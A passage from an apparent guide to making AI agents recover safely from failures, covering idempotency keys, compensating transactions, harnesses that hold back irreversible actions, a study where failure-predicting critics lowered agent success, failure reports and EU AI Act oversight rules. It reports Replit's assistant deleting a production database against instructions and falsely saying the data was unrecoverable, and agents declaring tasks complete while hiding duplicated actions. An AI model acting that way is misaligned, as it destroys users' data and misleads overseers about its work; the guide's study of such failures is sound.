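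Keys also need support from the service that receives them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply after a completed action. Two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the lost reply in only 46.7% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. Blind retries duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Adding keys to every request raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, though this difference is uncertain. Only three of the twelve tested operations recognised the keys, and on those three, keys prevented every duplicate.

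### Undoing a completed action

An idempotency key can't help if the refund went through only once but should not have gone through at all. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed handling long database operations that fail partway by dividing each one into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Either all the transactions complete, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did.

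If the shop discovers that the returned furniture never arrived, its compensating action might be to charge the customer $2,000 again. The customer still sees both the refund and the new charge, may already have spent the money and may dispute the charge. The shop should therefore check the delivery first and leave irreversible actions, such as the email, until last.

Restoring the agent's own state cannot replace compensation. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. Few agent designs do more than restore this state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

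Some recent systems treat a whole agent task as one transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lets a task commit, or become final, only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise reverses or compensates for its effects. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), the harness carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the task commits.

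In a test of 30 customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call, Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leftover effects. Most alternatives managed 0–7%, but replaying from a checkpoint reached 53%, only one task fewer than Atomix. Atomix's advantage was clearer in a separate test of irreversible messages, where it blocked all 500 that should not have been sent and released all 500 valid ones. This depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If they label the email tool as reversible, the message goes out at once.

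*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks in which each step looks acceptable but the combination does not. For example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises it and posts the summary to a group chat. The system makes local changes on a copy and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14.

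Holding actions back can make an agent's report wrong. Atomix returns the status "queued" for an email, and an agent that reports the email as sent would be wrong if the task later fails. The final report has to wait until the harness can confirm whether the task committed. Holding actions back also doesn't prevent a refund of the wrong amount from committing if no check covers the amount.

### When stopping is worth the cost

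The earlier rule for withholding a total also works for stopping. If *p* is the probability that continuing leads to a silent error, the agent should stop when

p × cost of a silent error > cost of stopping.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $2,000 and a person needs $40 worth of time to check a refund. If the person catches every error, the agent should stop when *p* is above 40/2,000, or 2%. If the person catches only 80% of errors, stopping saves an average of $1,600 per wrong refund, and the threshold rises to 40/1,600, or 2.5%.

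Estimating *p* is the hard part, especially after a shift. By the earlier formula for clean tests, the shop needs about 150 correct refunds in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. All of them must date from after the change, and somebody has to check each one. At ten refunds a day, this takes 15 days and costs $6,000.

The shop can still make a reasonable decision with a rough estimate of the error rate. If it thinks the rate could be as high as 10%, sending a $2,000 refund without a check could cost $200 on average, while a check costs $40. At a 10% error rate, checking saves money on average for any refund above $400. The shop could let the agent send smaller refunds and pass larger ones to a person until it has more evidence. It should also limit the daily total, because a shift can make the agent get every small refund wrong.

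### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

The stopping rule assumes that stopping an agent doesn't turn a good result into a bad one. That may be true when a person takes over, but developers often respond to a predicted failure by correcting the agent and letting it continue. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions make such corrections useful.

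They trained a small language model as a critic to estimate, during a run, whether the agent would fail. On tasks the critic had not seen, it had an AUROC of 0.94. If it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The critic could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, four versions in all.

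The benchmarks were GAIA, HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Benchmark | Agent | Without critic | With critic (range of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
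| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Using the original probabilities to decide when to undo actions cut MiniMax's success on HotPotQA by 26 percentage points and left GLM's unchanged. No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it failed almost every task without help.

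Vasudev and colleagues explain this by comparing the runs that an intervention rescues with those it disrupts. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that the critic rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only if *f* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

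In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes. In 100 such runs, the critic would rescue about 11 of the 89 failures and disrupt about 6 of the 11 successes. Intervening helps here because the failure rate is above the break-even point of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. If an agent with the same rescue and disruption rates failed only 36% of the time, the critic would rescue about 4 of 100 runs and disrupt about 36.

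The researchers recommend a trial of this size before any developer switches on such a critic. The trial is a useful precaution but gives a rough answer, because at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks contain only about five successes from which to estimate *d*.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks the agent was about to solve. After losing a correct answer, the agent often changed its approach, triggered the critic again and never recovered. In one test on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% when the harness intervened just as often but at random. Even a critic with perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

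The study covers one small critic and two simple interventions, and it includes only 30 tasks from GAIA. A larger critic predicted failure no better, although it had little training data. The results also don't show that halting is harmful. If a critic wrongly stops a good refund and a person completes it, the shop loses $40 rather than the refund. But the critic would be too inaccurate for applying the 2% threshold, because even after recalibration its probabilities differed from the observed rates by 13 to 15 percentage points on average.

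*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) draws a similar lesson for programming agents and recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. Restarting is one such action, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues mention a system that uses 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs. Restarting is safe for a run that has only read data, but a run that has issued a refund needs the stored key before it restarts.

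### What a failure report should contain

Suppose the provider answers the refund request with a server error. Stripe warns that the refund may have gone through anyway, and that retrying with the same key only returns the same error. Somebody now has to investigate. A report that says "refund failed" could lead that person to pay again. A better one might contain the following:

| Part of the report | Example |
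|---|---|
| What is finished and what is not | Refund of $2,000 for return 1182: unknown. Records: on hold. Email: not sent. |
| Evidence | The provider returned error 500 at 14:02 and again at 14:03, with the same key. |
| What to do | Look up the refund in the provider's account. |
| What not to do | Do not issue a new refund until the outcome is known. |
| Who decides, and by when | The payments team, today, because the customer expects an answer by 18:00. |

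This report should go to someone with access to the payment account. The developer needs a separate ticket with the log of the run, the point where the error began, any evidence against that diagnosis, and what the agent tried in response. Other programs need to receive "unknown" as a separate status, because a program that can record only "paid" or "unpaid" will have to guess.

The harness should fill in the facts from its own records, because the agent may not have them. Li's agents could list any action whose outcome they considered uncertain, but in 80% of the runs with a duplicate, they declared the task completed and listed nothing.

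An agent's report of its own failure can be wrong, as it was when Replit's assistant deleted a production database in the case mentioned earlier. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the assistant to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. It deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he questioned it, it admitted the deletion but told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the report, the loss would have been permanent. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a separation between test and production databases, which makes such a deletion harder.

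### Too many alarms

Hospitals have long seen what happens to staff when most alarms are false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded the alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

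Staff who hear this many false alarms may respond late or switch them off. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. The causes included alarms that staff had turned off and alarms that nobody could hear. These reports suggest that adding alarms can make a service less safe, though they don't measure how often overload causes harm.

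A shift can also flood the shop with alerts. If an update to the payment service makes 300 refunds fail in an hour, 300 messages would hide any unrelated failure. The harness should send one alert that gives the common cause, the number of refunds and their total value, with the list attached. The shop should also record how often each type of alarm leads somebody to act. A type that almost never does belongs in a weekly summary, unless the rare real case is very costly.

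### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on the system, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If an agent is halfway through a refund, ending the program might not meet that standard.

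Article 14 gives people the means to stop a system but does not require the system to stop itself. *Article 15*, on the same European Commission site, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The means "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes them as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries.

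None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would probably be high-risk.
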